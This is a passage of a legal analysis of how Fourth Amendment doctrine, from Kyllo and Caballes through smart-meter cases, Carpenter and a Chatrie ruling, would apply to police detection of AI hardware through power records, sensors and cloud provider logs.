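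Suppose engineers built a sensor that stayed silent unless a computer was making illegal images or running a prohibited training job. Officers would learn only of the illegal use, which the owner had no right to hide, and innocent people would lose no privacy. Stevens argued in his *Kyllo* dissent that similar equipment, able to detect only deadly bacteria or new explosives, should need no warrant. *Chatrie* does not clearly rule out using such a sensor without a warrant. Kagan wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, but the test in *Caballes* is what a technique is able to find, which officers can know beforehand. Her opinion does not mention *Caballes*.

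The dog-sniff argument fails today because nobody has a sensor that detects only illegal computing. Heat, power and radio signals show how heavily a computer is being used and sometimes for what kind of work, but not whether the work is legal. The classifiers that researchers have tested detect training, which is almost always lawful. Under the reasoning of *Caballes*, using a device that detects lawful activity in a home is a search, like using a thermal imager and unlike a dog sniff.

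Real detectors also make mistakes. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a study in which dogs gave false alarms between 12.5% and 60% of the time, depending on how long they had been searching. The majority replied that the record contained no such evidence and that the trial judge had found this dog reliable. An AI detector might give fewer false alarms, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged only about 3% of the runs that were not training.

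But a computing sensor's mistakes would reveal more than a dog's. Caballes had not claimed that a dog's false alert discloses anything private about the owner. A false alert from a computing sensor would reveal that someone in the house was running a long, heavy job, perhaps a game or a scientific simulation. Police would then use the alert to justify going in. Souter made the same point about the dog, whose signal leads officers to open a closed space and see whatever is there, including the owner's private papers. For a home user, that space would be the house and everything on the computer's disk.

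Officials might argue that AI is too dangerous for such limits. Souter and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the other dissenter, both left open the use of dogs to detect explosives. Souter explained that what counts as a reasonable search depends partly on the risk. On that view, the danger of an AI model could help justify a search, but it would still be a search.

Congress could make this kind of monitoring more like the dog sniff in *Caballes* by making it a crime to own certain chips without a licence. An unlicensed chip would then be contraband, and a sensor that detected only unlicensed chips would resemble the dog. But licensed and unlicensed chips of the same model give off the same heat and radio signals, so the sensor would need some other way to tell them apart, such as a signal from the chip itself.

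The Supreme Court has not decided whether police may aim even a perfect detector at a house from the street. Florida argued in *Jardines* that a drug dog cannot invade any legitimate privacy, but the Court avoided the point by relying on the officers' entry onto the porch. Kagan, joined by Ginsburg and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would also have found a search under *Kyllo*, because she regarded a trained drug dog as a specialised device that the public does not generally use. Alito and three others, including Chief Justice John Roberts, would have found no search. Two justices on each side of that disagreement also decided *Chatrie*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Chatrie* that he would drop the test based on expectations of privacy and ask whether officials had looked something over to find something. That definition would seem to cover any detector aimed at a house.

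## May police use electricity records to find AI hardware?

The electricity company already measures how much power a house uses, so police don't need a thermal camera to find out. American police have long used power records to look for indoor cannabis, and Danny Kyllo's utility bills helped agents get their warrant. Cannabis lamps, like AI servers, draw a lot of power for long hours, so these cases are the closest precedent for looking for AI hardware.

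The law was fairly simple when electricity meters gave only one total for the month. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed police to obtain these readings from a utility without a warrant because it thought customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Smart meters take thousands of readings a month, which show when a household uses power as well as how much.

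### Smart meters in Naperville

Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. The city replaced residents' meters with smart ones that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it recorded just as much data. A group of residents sued, alleging that the readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. Researchers can work out some of this because refrigerators, televisions and grow lamps each draw power in a distinctive pattern.

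In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), Judge Michael Kanne held for a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel that collecting smart-meter readings was a search. He relied on *Kyllo*, where the thermal imager had shown only that part of a house was hot. Naperville's data revealed at least as much, and police could use them to infer with more confidence that a home had grow lamps, for many homes and over many years. Smart meters were also not yet in general public use.

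The city argued that the third-party doctrine applied because residents had chosen to buy its electricity. Kanne answered that no third party was involved, since the city owned the utility. He added that the argument would fail even if one had been involved, because "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all".

But the search was reasonable, so the city needed no warrant. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and nobody entered a home. The city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. Kanne added that, as far as the court knew, using too much electricity was "not yet a crime in Naperville". The court weighed the intrusion on privacy against the benefits of the meters, which helped the utility restore power after failures, charge less when demand was low and send fewer people out to read meters.

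The judges warned that their conclusion could change if a city took readings at shorter intervals, or if police or other officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. A search for AI hardware could meet both conditions. Its purpose would be to find offenders, and the data would have to leave the utility. Officials would want much more frequent readings, because fifteen-minute readings are far too coarse to show the pattern of electricity use during AI training.

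A court that followed *Naperville* would probably require a warrant before police could search households' smart-meter data. But the decision binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the case did not involve a police programme.

### Criticism from both sides

The law professor Orin Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, doubted that the collection was a search. The agents in *Kyllo* brought a new tool to a stranger's house, he observed, while Naperville's utility only recorded how much electricity it had delivered. Under the Supreme Court's undercover-agent cases, a person who deals directly with the government can't object when the government keeps a record of the dealing. Kerr therefore thought the absence of a third party weakened the residents' claim, whereas Kanne had thought it strengthened the claim.

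Kerr also noticed that the court had no evidence about what the meters revealed, because the case was at an early stage, when judges must assume that the complaint is true. The complaint cited academic studies. He found the "general public use" point odd too, since it seemed to mean that constitutional limits would disappear once smart meters became common. *The Fourth Amendment in Your Shower* (Franklin, 2021) cites a forecast that 93% of American customers will have a smart meter by 2030.

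Franklin argues that the court was too lenient because it gave too little weight to the home and to what years of accumulated readings reveal. Under the rule she proposes, government bodies, including city-owned utilities, would need a warrant or the customer's consent to collect detailed data about an identifiable household.

Kerr's point about the utility's own records is a good argument against calling the collection a search, because a utility has to measure what it sells. It is less persuasive once the police are involved. People choose what to tell an undercover agent, but a household can't choose what its meter records, except by turning things off.

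### The Sacramento programme

Police in Sacramento used smart-meter data to look for suspects for about a decade. Around 2014, a police captain arranged with the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility with about 650,000 customers, to request lists of homes that used a lot of power.

The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes the latest version of the police requests for electricity data. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) for all residential customers in each zip code who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. SMUD sent names, addresses and monthly totals. The employee removed the homes outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then kept only the homes whose consumption followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, the usual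 lighting schedules for mature and young cannabis plants, respectively.

Customers who had used between 2,800 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours generally got a warning letter giving them 30 days to correct any violation. When a customer had used more than 8,000, officers investigated further and applied for a search warrant if they found probable cause.

This process could start without anyone being under suspicion. For the court case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, summarized the requests in *AALN v SMUD* (2025). In one from November 2015, the county sheriff's department wrote "High Watts User/Possible indoor marijuana grows" in the space for the customer's name.

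EFF, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, reports that SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips. The threshold was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014. The city said it lowered the threshold because growers had switched to more efficient equipment, but each reduction also took in more ordinary households. According to EFF, SMUD analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could put a home on the list, and one analyst said they had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours themselves the month before.

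Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, became a plaintiff after sheriff's deputies came to his house and told him SMUD had reported high electricity use. In his account on EFF's website, one deputy put a hand over his gun, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him when he asked for a warrant. Nguyen had never grown cannabis, and he used more power than average because of a spinal injury.

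EFF also alleged that the programme targeted Asian residents, and that owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of the city's fines for growing cannabis. In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD denies that it narrowed its lists to Asian-sounding names and describes the discrimination claim as all but abandoned.

The city's best argument was that it had no other way to find illegal growers early, because by the time anyone complained, the fires and violent crime that came with grow houses would already have happened. Nearly 97% of its investigations of illegal growing had begun with SMUD's data. That figure shows how heavily the police relied on the lists, but not how often the lists were right.

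### Why the utility lost

On 20 November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had broken section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code, which requires publicly owned utilities to keep customers' consumption data confidential. SMUD had relied on an exception in the state's public records law for an "ongoing investigation", a claim preprinted on its request form. Chang held that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, without any report or other evidence of a crime, were not an investigation.

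The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) turned the ruling into an order on 8 January. It requires SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code under that exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. Police can still ask about a single address that they have reason to investigate.

The plaintiffs lost their constitutional claim. They had brought it under the search clause of the California Constitution, not the Fourth Amendment, so the court did not decide how the Fourth Amendment applies. SMUD and the city had argued that under California case law nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity a home receives. SMUD added that it was not a law enforcement agency and that it took readings hourly. It said the plaintiffs' own expert had long considered readings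 more than half an hour apart harmless to privacy.

EFF thinks the judge missed the main problem, which was that SMUD searched the hourly readings on behalf of the police. The objection seems right. Police never saw those readings, but they learned from the final list which homes had matched a lighting schedule, which is a fact about what was going on inside. If hourly readings revealed nothing about the inside of a home, searching them would have been pointless.

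SMUD is unlikely to appeal the ruling. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) quotes the utility as saying it was grateful to be relieved of "labor-intensive" requests and would "happily comply". But a California trial court's decisions do not bind other courts, and a privacy statute is easier to change than a constitution. If the state legislature wanted utilities to report suspected AI hardware, it could add an exception to section 8381, and the constitutional question would arise again.

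### A server in a spare room

Suppose someone keeps an AI server at home that draws 10 kilowatts all day and night:

10 kilowatts × 24 hours × 30 days = 7,200 kilowatt-hours a month.

That is about eight times what an average American home uses, and just above Sacramento's 2014 threshold of 7,000. Under the later rules, the server alone would be in the warning-letter range. But it might never have reached the final list, because it draws the same power day and night and so follows neither of the cannabis cycles. Police looking for servers would instead ask the utility for customers with flat loads, which are easy to find in hourly readings, though this search would also find people mining cryptocurrency.

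Even a correct match would probably not reveal a crime. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for Reflection AI's hardware, 10 kilowatts would run about seven chips. At the speed of Reflection's chips, they would perform about 7×10^21 operations a month. They would need more than a thousand years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's and New York's laws, and about 14 months to reach the European Union's lowest threshold. The owner could be fine-tuning or running a model, which is normally legal. Sacramento's police, by contrast, were looking for something that a city ordinance prohibited.

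A search of electricity records for heavy users would miss a person who makes illegal images on a home graphics card. Even running nonstop for a month, the card would use only about a third as much electricity as an average household, so a threshold low enough to flag it would flag nearly everybody.

### How often a match would be right

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many homes contain such servers or how well a utility could detect them. Suppose that 1 home in 10,000 has one, that the test flags 90% of the homes that do, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the homes that don't. The share of flagged homes that really have a server is:

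(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%.

Among 650,000 homes, 65 would have a server. The test would find about 58 of them and would also flag about 6,500 homes without one. Over a hundred households would come under suspicion for each server that police found. The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

| Homes wrongly flagged | False alarms among 650,000 homes | Share of flags that are right |
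|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6,500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 650 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 65 | 47% |

Repeating the test every three months, as Sacramento did, would help much less than one might expect, because a family with a heated pool and two electric cars would probably be flagged each time.

A separate kind of evidence would help far more. If police also had records of chip purchases that were as accurate as the power test, and the two methods' errors were independent, a home flagged by both would have a server about 45% of the time. Power records can therefore be useful to police who already suspect a particular address. But a list drawn from power records alone would fall far short of the "fair probability" of a crime that a magistrate needs, even if having the server were illegal.

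### When the utility is a private company

Most Americans buy their electricity from investor-owned companies, which changes the first step of the *Naperville* analysis. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that reads its own meters, so the collection is not a search. The constitutional question arises when police ask for the data. Franklin notes that the third-party doctrine then becomes relevant.

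Kanne doubted that the third-party doctrine would cover smart-meter data. He compared the data to the phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which the Supreme Court had protected partly because people can hardly live without a phone. But he didn't need that argument to decide a case about a city-owned utility, so later courts are free to disregard it. In a case about a private utility, whether the doctrine applies would be the central issue. If police had the company sort its customers by consumption pattern, as SMUD did, residents could also argue that the company had become a government agent.

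State law may give customers stronger protection. SMUD described section 8381 as similar to the non-disclosure rules for California's large private utilities, such as Pacific Gas and Electric. The exception SMUD tried to use is part of the public records law, which applies to government bodies, so a private utility could not rely on it.

These rules still allow disclosure under subpoenas and court orders. According to *Call Logs?*, a post by the American Civil Liberties Union, San Diego Gas & Electric disclosed the smart-meter records of more than 4,000 customers in 2012 in response to legal demands. It is unclear how many of the demands came from police and how many from parties to private lawsuits.

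### When the customer is a company

A business has a weaker constitutional claim than a household to keep its power records private, because both *Kyllo* and *Naperville* rested on the special protection of the home. A statute could protect a business better than the Constitution does. The order against SMUD refers to "customer information" without limiting it to households, although the police had asked only about homes.

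Officials looking for a very large training run would not need to search everyone's records. The 45-megawatt site calculated earlier would use about 32 million kilowatt-hours a month. Few customers of any utility use that much, and the utility would know who they are because it has to plan its network around such loads. A request for one such site's records is much more specific than a request for the records of a whole zip code. Officials could not find smaller firms this way, because their loads look like those of ordinary businesses.

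Power records are least useful when the person using the chips is not the utility's customer. In a shared data centre the operator usually has the account, so the utility's meter measures all the tenants together. A cloud customer who trains a model in a provider's building in another state has no electricity account there. To find that customer, investigators would have to go to the cloud provider.

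## How far do the cell-location rulings protect records held by companies?

A cloud provider has records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and who paid. Whether investigators need a warrant to obtain those records depends mainly on the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about a bank and a telephone company. Since 2018 the Court has twice refused to apply the doctrine to records of where people's phones have been. The justices disagree about what else those rulings protect.

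### Bank records and dialled numbers

The doctrine largely goes back to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). In January 1973, firemen found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a burning Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took subpoenas to the presidents of his two banks, demanding all records of his accounts since the previous October. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents and, unlike a warrant, needs neither probable cause nor a judge's approval beforehand. The banks handed over copies of his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him.

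Justice Lewis Powell wrote for seven justices that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in these records. They belonged to the banks, which had taken part in the transactions. The checks were commercial instruments, not confidential letters, and bank employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. According to Powell, people who reveal their affairs to someone else risk that person telling the government, even if they trusted that person to keep the information secret.

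Miller objected that the government itself had required banks to keep such records, through the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Powell replied that the requirement made no difference. By that reasoning, Congress could require cloud providers to log large computing jobs without giving customers any new constitutional claim to the logs. Miller also could not challenge the subpoenas, and the banks could have but did not. A cloud customer would likewise have to rely on the provider to object.

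The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the phone numbers a suspect dialled. After a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore, she began to receive threatening and obscene calls from someone who said he was the robber. Police traced a car she had seen to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from his home, using a device called a pen register. The next day it recorded a call to McDonough's home.

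Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, held that this was not a search. The microphone in *Katz* had picked up a conversation, which a pen register cannot do. Callers have to give the company a number to be connected, and they see their long-distance calls listed on the bill. Smith pointed out that the company did not normally record local calls like his. Blackmun answered that the Fourth Amendment could not depend on a company's billing practices, and that Smith had given the number to equipment that could record it. That argument would also cover data that a cloud provider could log but usually does not.

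Justice Potter Stewart dissented because a list of the numbers someone has called can reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that people accept a risk only if they have a realistic alternative, and that they could not do without telephones. About forty years later, a majority of the Court adopted versions of both arguments for mobile phones.

### From GPS trackers to phone records

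In *United States v. Jones* (2012), federal agents attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that the agents had searched him but disagreed about why (Thompson 2012, Congressional Research Service). The majority relied on the agents' physical interference with the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. He reasoned that before computers, police rarely followed a car for weeks because it was difficult and expensive, so people reasonably expected that nobody was recording their every trip.

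Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed that such tracking invades privacy. She added that even brief tracking can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* reports that she also questioned the third-party doctrine, calling it "ill suited to the digital age". Five justices had thus accepted that people can expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even on public streets.

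*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this idea to records held by a company. After a man arrested for store robberies in Detroit named accomplices, prosecutors obtained court orders for the phone records of Timothy Carpenter and others. The orders required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause. Carpenter's carriers produced 12,898 location points covering 127 days. The records showed which antennas his phone had used, which placed it within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

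Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of five that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. He asked two questions to decide whether the third-party doctrine applied:

1. **How revealing are the records?** A phone goes with its owner into private homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers kept the records for up to five years and for everyone, so police could reconstruct the movements of people they had not suspected at the time.
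2. **Did the person truly share them?** People can hardly take part in modern society without a phone, and it creates the records without their doing anything beyond switching it on.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not disturb *Miller*, *Smith*, or the use of ordinary tools such as security cameras, and it did not consider techniques used for foreign affairs or national security. He expected the government to keep using subpoenas in the overwhelming majority of investigations. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought it made no sense to single out location records, because police could still get months of someone's credit card purchases and phone calls without a warrant.

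### The credit union robbery

On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and took $195,000. Cameras had recorded him approaching from beside a church, apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him.

In June they got a warrant addressed to Google. It relied on Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The officers drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, a "geofence", and the warrant set out three steps:

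- Google gave them anonymous data on every phone inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
- The officers chose nine of the 19, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, outside the circle as well as inside.
- The officers chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and afterwards left towards a residential area. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit's fourteen judges split evenly over whether there had been a search.

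The Supreme Court ruled in June, by six votes to three, that there had been a search. The government had mainly argued that two hours of data were too little to matter. Justice Elena Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal private matters, such as who attended a political rally, and that under *Kyllo* the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum quantity of information. She added that a time limit barely restricts police who can search a database of everyone's movements and choose the two hours they want. A limit would also be hard to administer. If six hours were exempt, she asked, could an officer request the morning's data and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon's?

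The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Kagan applied the two questions from *Carpenter* to Location History and found the case for protection at least as strong. The service recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Users also looked at their own records, for instance to remember a restaurant. Kagan compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

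The government replied that, unlike Carpenter, Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Location History was off until a user turned it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan gave three answers. Google prompted people repeatedly, often warning them that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without saying how often it would record their location. A rule based on popularity would be unworkable, because nobody could tell in advance how many users made a service unavoidable. And almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to opt in to something. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

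### The other justices

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have abandoned both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the data were among Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment. Google's terms called the data the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Many states treat computer data as property. Gorsuch compared Google to a valet, who takes a driver's keys without becoming the car's owner. He therefore thought the government had searched Chatrie's property as soon as it made Google look through the data.

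Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan and would also have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant provided only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list. It set no criteria for doing so and did not require them to return to the magistrate. The officers at first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they then tracked had travelled to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

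Alito's dissent partly questioned whether the Court should have taken the case, since the good-faith exception would probably keep Chatrie in prison anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only that part. On the merits, Alito thought Google was in the same position as Miller's bank, because it used the data for its own business, including advertising. He also argued that police had received a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, not his files, and that nobody owns facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the rest of the dissent. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

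Alito pressed the majority hardest on the limits of its rule. Bank cards are about as hard to live without as phones, and their records can show which clinics and churches someone visits, yet *Miller* still lets police obtain those records without a warrant. He asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, but Kagan did not say.

She also left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether the good-faith exception still applied. Emergencies can still justify a search without a warrant. Her holding covers phone-location information. She did not revisit *Carpenter*'s reservation about national security, which a government would probably invoke if it saw AI training as a security threat. The technique is now obsolete, because Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can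 no longer answer such warrants. A cloud provider could not get rid of its billing records in the same way, because it needs them to charge its customers.

### How revealing are computing records?

No court has put *Carpenter*'s two questions to records of computing, so the answers can only be arguments by analogy.

The simplest record is the bill, which shows the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours used. These may suggest that a company trained a model above a legal threshold, but they do not show where anyone went or whom they met. Companies have a particularly weak claim to protection, because Roberts contrasted phone-location records with corporate tax and payroll ledgers, and a bill for chips looks much more like those ledgers.

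Providers can also collect much more detailed data. Rahman and Tajdari's method for detecting training took nine readings from each chip every second, or 777,600 a day, more than a thousand times as many data points as Location History collected on a phone. But the number of readings is a poor measure of their effect on privacy. These readings describe the work of a machine. They could show when a firm started, abandoned and restarted its experiments, which would be valuable to a rival, but the Court has so far protected phone records because of what they reveal about a person's life.

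A customer's strongest argument is that the logs cover many people and go back a long way. An official could ask a provider for every account that had used more than a certain number of chip-hours in the past two years, much as the police asked Google for every phone near the credit union. The official would not need to suspect anyone on the list, and most of the customers listed would have done nothing wrong. Ohm's *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter* treats this reach as one of three parts of the test, along with how revealing the records are and whether people can avoid creating them. On that reading, one of the three parts would strongly favour the customer.

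But Kagan considered reach in judging how revealing the records were, and bank records have the same reach. The law requires banks to keep them for every depositor, for years, and the Court has not overruled *Miller*. So reach alone can't be enough to require a warrant. It makes a revealing record more intrusive, but a list of chip-hours shows only how much computing each person used, even if it covers everyone.

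*Miller* offers one argument against demanding every customer's records. Powell noted that the subpoenas in that case were narrow and that officials had not made a wide-ranging, unreviewed inquiry into intimate areas of people's lives. A demand for the logs of all a provider's customers would be wide-ranging, but few judges would call the hours a company rents chips intimate.

### Did the customer share them?

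Someone who rents a cluster signs a contract, chooses the machines and receives an invoice. The provider supplies the hardware and charges for its use as well as storing the customer's information. In that respect it resembles the bank in Miller, which was a party to the transactions it recorded. Very few people need thousands of chips, and those who do can sometimes buy their own. Kagan's rule protects people doing the ordinary things that phone users do, which don't include renting a cluster.

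The customer could answer that Kagan refused to assess services one by one or count how many people use each. Many businesses can't realistically operate without cloud computing, and a business that rents machines, like Chatrie, doesn't want officials to see its activity. This is a fair reading of her reasoning, but it goes well beyond her holding, which she repeatedly tied to mobile phones.

The argument is stronger for the chip readings than for the bill. Customers know that the provider counts their hours, because they pay for them. They may not know that it also stores power and temperature readings, which build up automatically, like the antenna records in *Carpenter*. The government would cite *Smith*, where it was enough that the phone company's equipment could have recorded the dialed number. Since *Carpenter*, though, *Smith* has been most secure as a precedent for records that reveal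 little, so a court would return to the first question, how much the readings reveal.

A warrant requirement for billing records would also probably not get five votes on the present Court. The three dissenters in *Chatrie* would almost certainly reject it. Gorsuch asks what belongs to the customer, and customers cannot edit or delete a provider's invoices, although they may own the files they store with it. A customer would therefore need Kagan and all four justices who joined her opinion, including Roberts, who wrote in *Carpenter* that *Miller* still stood.

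The Fourth Amendment therefore probably lets the government obtain a customer's name, payments and chip-hours without a warrant, although statutes may require more. It is unsettled whether officials may also collect months of second-by-second readings without a warrant. The government has the better argument against a company and a less certain one against an individual. Alito's criticism could eventually change both answers. If the Court cannot explain why bank records deserve less protection than phone records, it may narrow *Miller*, and computing logs would gain protection along with bank statements.

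### Other records about the same people

A home user who makes illegal images offline leaves no usage logs with any provider. The shop that sold the graphics card has a record of the sale, and the site that supplied the model may have a record of the download. Alito said that purchase records fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, and nothing in Kagan's opinion clearly excludes them. The sale and download records would show only that someone bought a card and downloaded a lawful tool.

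Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use applies well to someone who makes the same images with a phone app, because using a chatbot or an image generator is much closer to sending an email than to renting a cluster. A court might extend that reasoning to the times and lengths of a person's sessions, though these reveal less than a map of the person's movements. The user's claim to protection is much stronger for the prompts and pictures themselves, which resemble the emails and photographs to which Kagan compared Location History.

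Computing records can also reveal location, since a cloud account may log the network address of each login. Roberts expressly declined to rule on business records that incidentally reveal location. Neither phone case would stop police who wanted only to know which account had rented the chips. If they used the login records to track the account holder's phone around a city, that would be much like what the police did in *Chatrie*, and a court would probably require a warrant.

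Smart-meter readings held by a private electricity company have a better claim to protection than cloud logs on both questions. They show activity inside a home, and nobody can realistically live without electricity or stop the meter from recording its use. *Chatrie* therefore strengthens Judge Kanne's doubt in *Naperville* that the third-party doctrine would cover them. A monthly total of electricity use is much less revealing, so the Eighth Circuit's 2011 decision in *McIntyre* is probably still good law.

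## What may the government learn from a cloud provider?

A customer who trains a model on rented machines leaves three kinds of information with the provider. Account data show who the customer is and how they pay. Usage metrics show how many chips ran, how long and how hard they ran, and the pattern of traffic between them. Content is whatever the customer stores or computes, such as code, training data, model weights and the prompts that people type into a finished model. American law protects content far more than the other two, for much the same reason that the Supreme Court, in Smith v. Maryland (1979), distinguished the phone numbers a person dials from what they say on the call.

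### What the provider can see

In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued for using cloud companies to help regulate AI. They compared providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, and to banks, which keep records to help stop money laundering. They wanted providers to keep records on very large customers, verify their activities and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules. Much of this would need only data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance.

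An invoice alone can rule out most customers. At the GB300 chip's peak rate of 2.25×10^15 operations a second, the fewest chip-hours that could contain 10^26 operations are:

10^26 ÷ (2.25×10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 12 million chip-hours.

At the speed Reflection AI achieved, a run of that size would take nearly 70 million chip-hours. A provider could therefore clear every customer who had rented fewer than 12 million chip-hours from the bill alone. That threshold would be lower for a customer who used a less precise number format, because chips run faster that way. A customer could also spread the work over several accounts or providers so that no single bill showed the total.

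Above the floor, the provider would need usage metrics to tell a large training run from a large chatbot service. Rahman and Tajdari's later experiments with chip readings suggest that this is easy when customers are honest and much harder when they disguise their work. Some of the biggest AI developers also own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company, so a regulator may have no independent provider to ask. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own provider and apply the same duties to it.

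Encryption can hide the content of a customer's files from a cloud provider, but the provider still has the billing records. Amazon has encrypted new files in its main storage service by default since January 2023, and Google also encrypts stored files by default. With default settings the provider usually manages the keys, so it can still unlock the files if a court orders it to. If customers keep their own keys, the provider can't read the stored files. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before working on it, so the files are unencrypted in the machine's memory while a training job runs.

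Confidential computing closes that gap by processing the data inside protected hardware that even the machine's owner cannot look into. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and how much power they drew. It could report that a customer had run 10,000 chips for a month, but not whether the training data described pathogens. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have had providers report models according to their dangerous capabilities, which a provider could not judge without seeing the model. Lu doubts that a provider could do so without building new decryption tools. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing could eventually help regulators too, by letting customers prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest.

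### Email, files and encryption

Lu's Fourth Amendment argument begins with the customer's own expectation of privacy, which is the first half of the *Katz* test. A customer who encrypts data clearly wants to keep it private, so this half is easy to meet. To show that the expectation is also reasonable, Lu relies on cases about closed containers. Police generally need a warrant to open a locked briefcase, and a federal court in Texas has compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container. A federal court in New York gave weight to a laptop's password and encryption, although it upheld the search on other grounds.

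Lu also discusses the Supreme Court's cases on mobile phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. One of its concerns was that a phone can open files stored elsewhere, so searching it could be like using a key found in a suspect's pocket to search the suspect's house. Cloud platforms hold even more than phones do. Lu concedes that training data may look less personal than someone's browsing history, but medical and financial data sets often contain confidential facts about identifiable people.

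Lu thinks the third-party doctrine removes protection from the metrics but not from the content. Appeals courts have refused to protect internet addresses, which don't reveal what a person wrote, and have treated the "to" and "from" lines of emails similarly. Records of chips rented and hours used are also routine business data, so Lu expects courts to treat them the same way.

The best authority for protecting content is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a case about email. Federal investigators suspected Steven Warshak's herbal supplement company of fraud. They used a subpoena and a court order that did not require probable cause to make his internet provider, NuVox, hand over about 27,000 emails. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. It compared NuVox to a post office or telephone company, which carries messages meant for other people,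 whereas Mitch Miller's bank had received his checks and deposit slips for its own use.

The court still allowed the emails as evidence against Warshak, because the investigators had relied in good faith on the statute that allowed the order. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But Justice Kennedy cited it in his *Carpenter* dissent, suggesting that the third-party doctrine may not cover the modern equivalents of a person's own papers. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, agreed.

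Encryption is a weaker basis for protection than Lu suggests. She reports Kerr's argument, from a 2001 article, that encryption cannot by itself create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared encrypting a message to writing in code or in a foreign language, and argued that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from working out what a text means once they lawfully have it. Courts have let tax investigators piece together shredded documents from a suspect's rubbish, for example. His critics reply that a modern key, unlike a foreign language, cannot be learned or guessed, and that the courts in some of his cases had other reasons for allowing the search, such as that the suspect had thrown the papers away.

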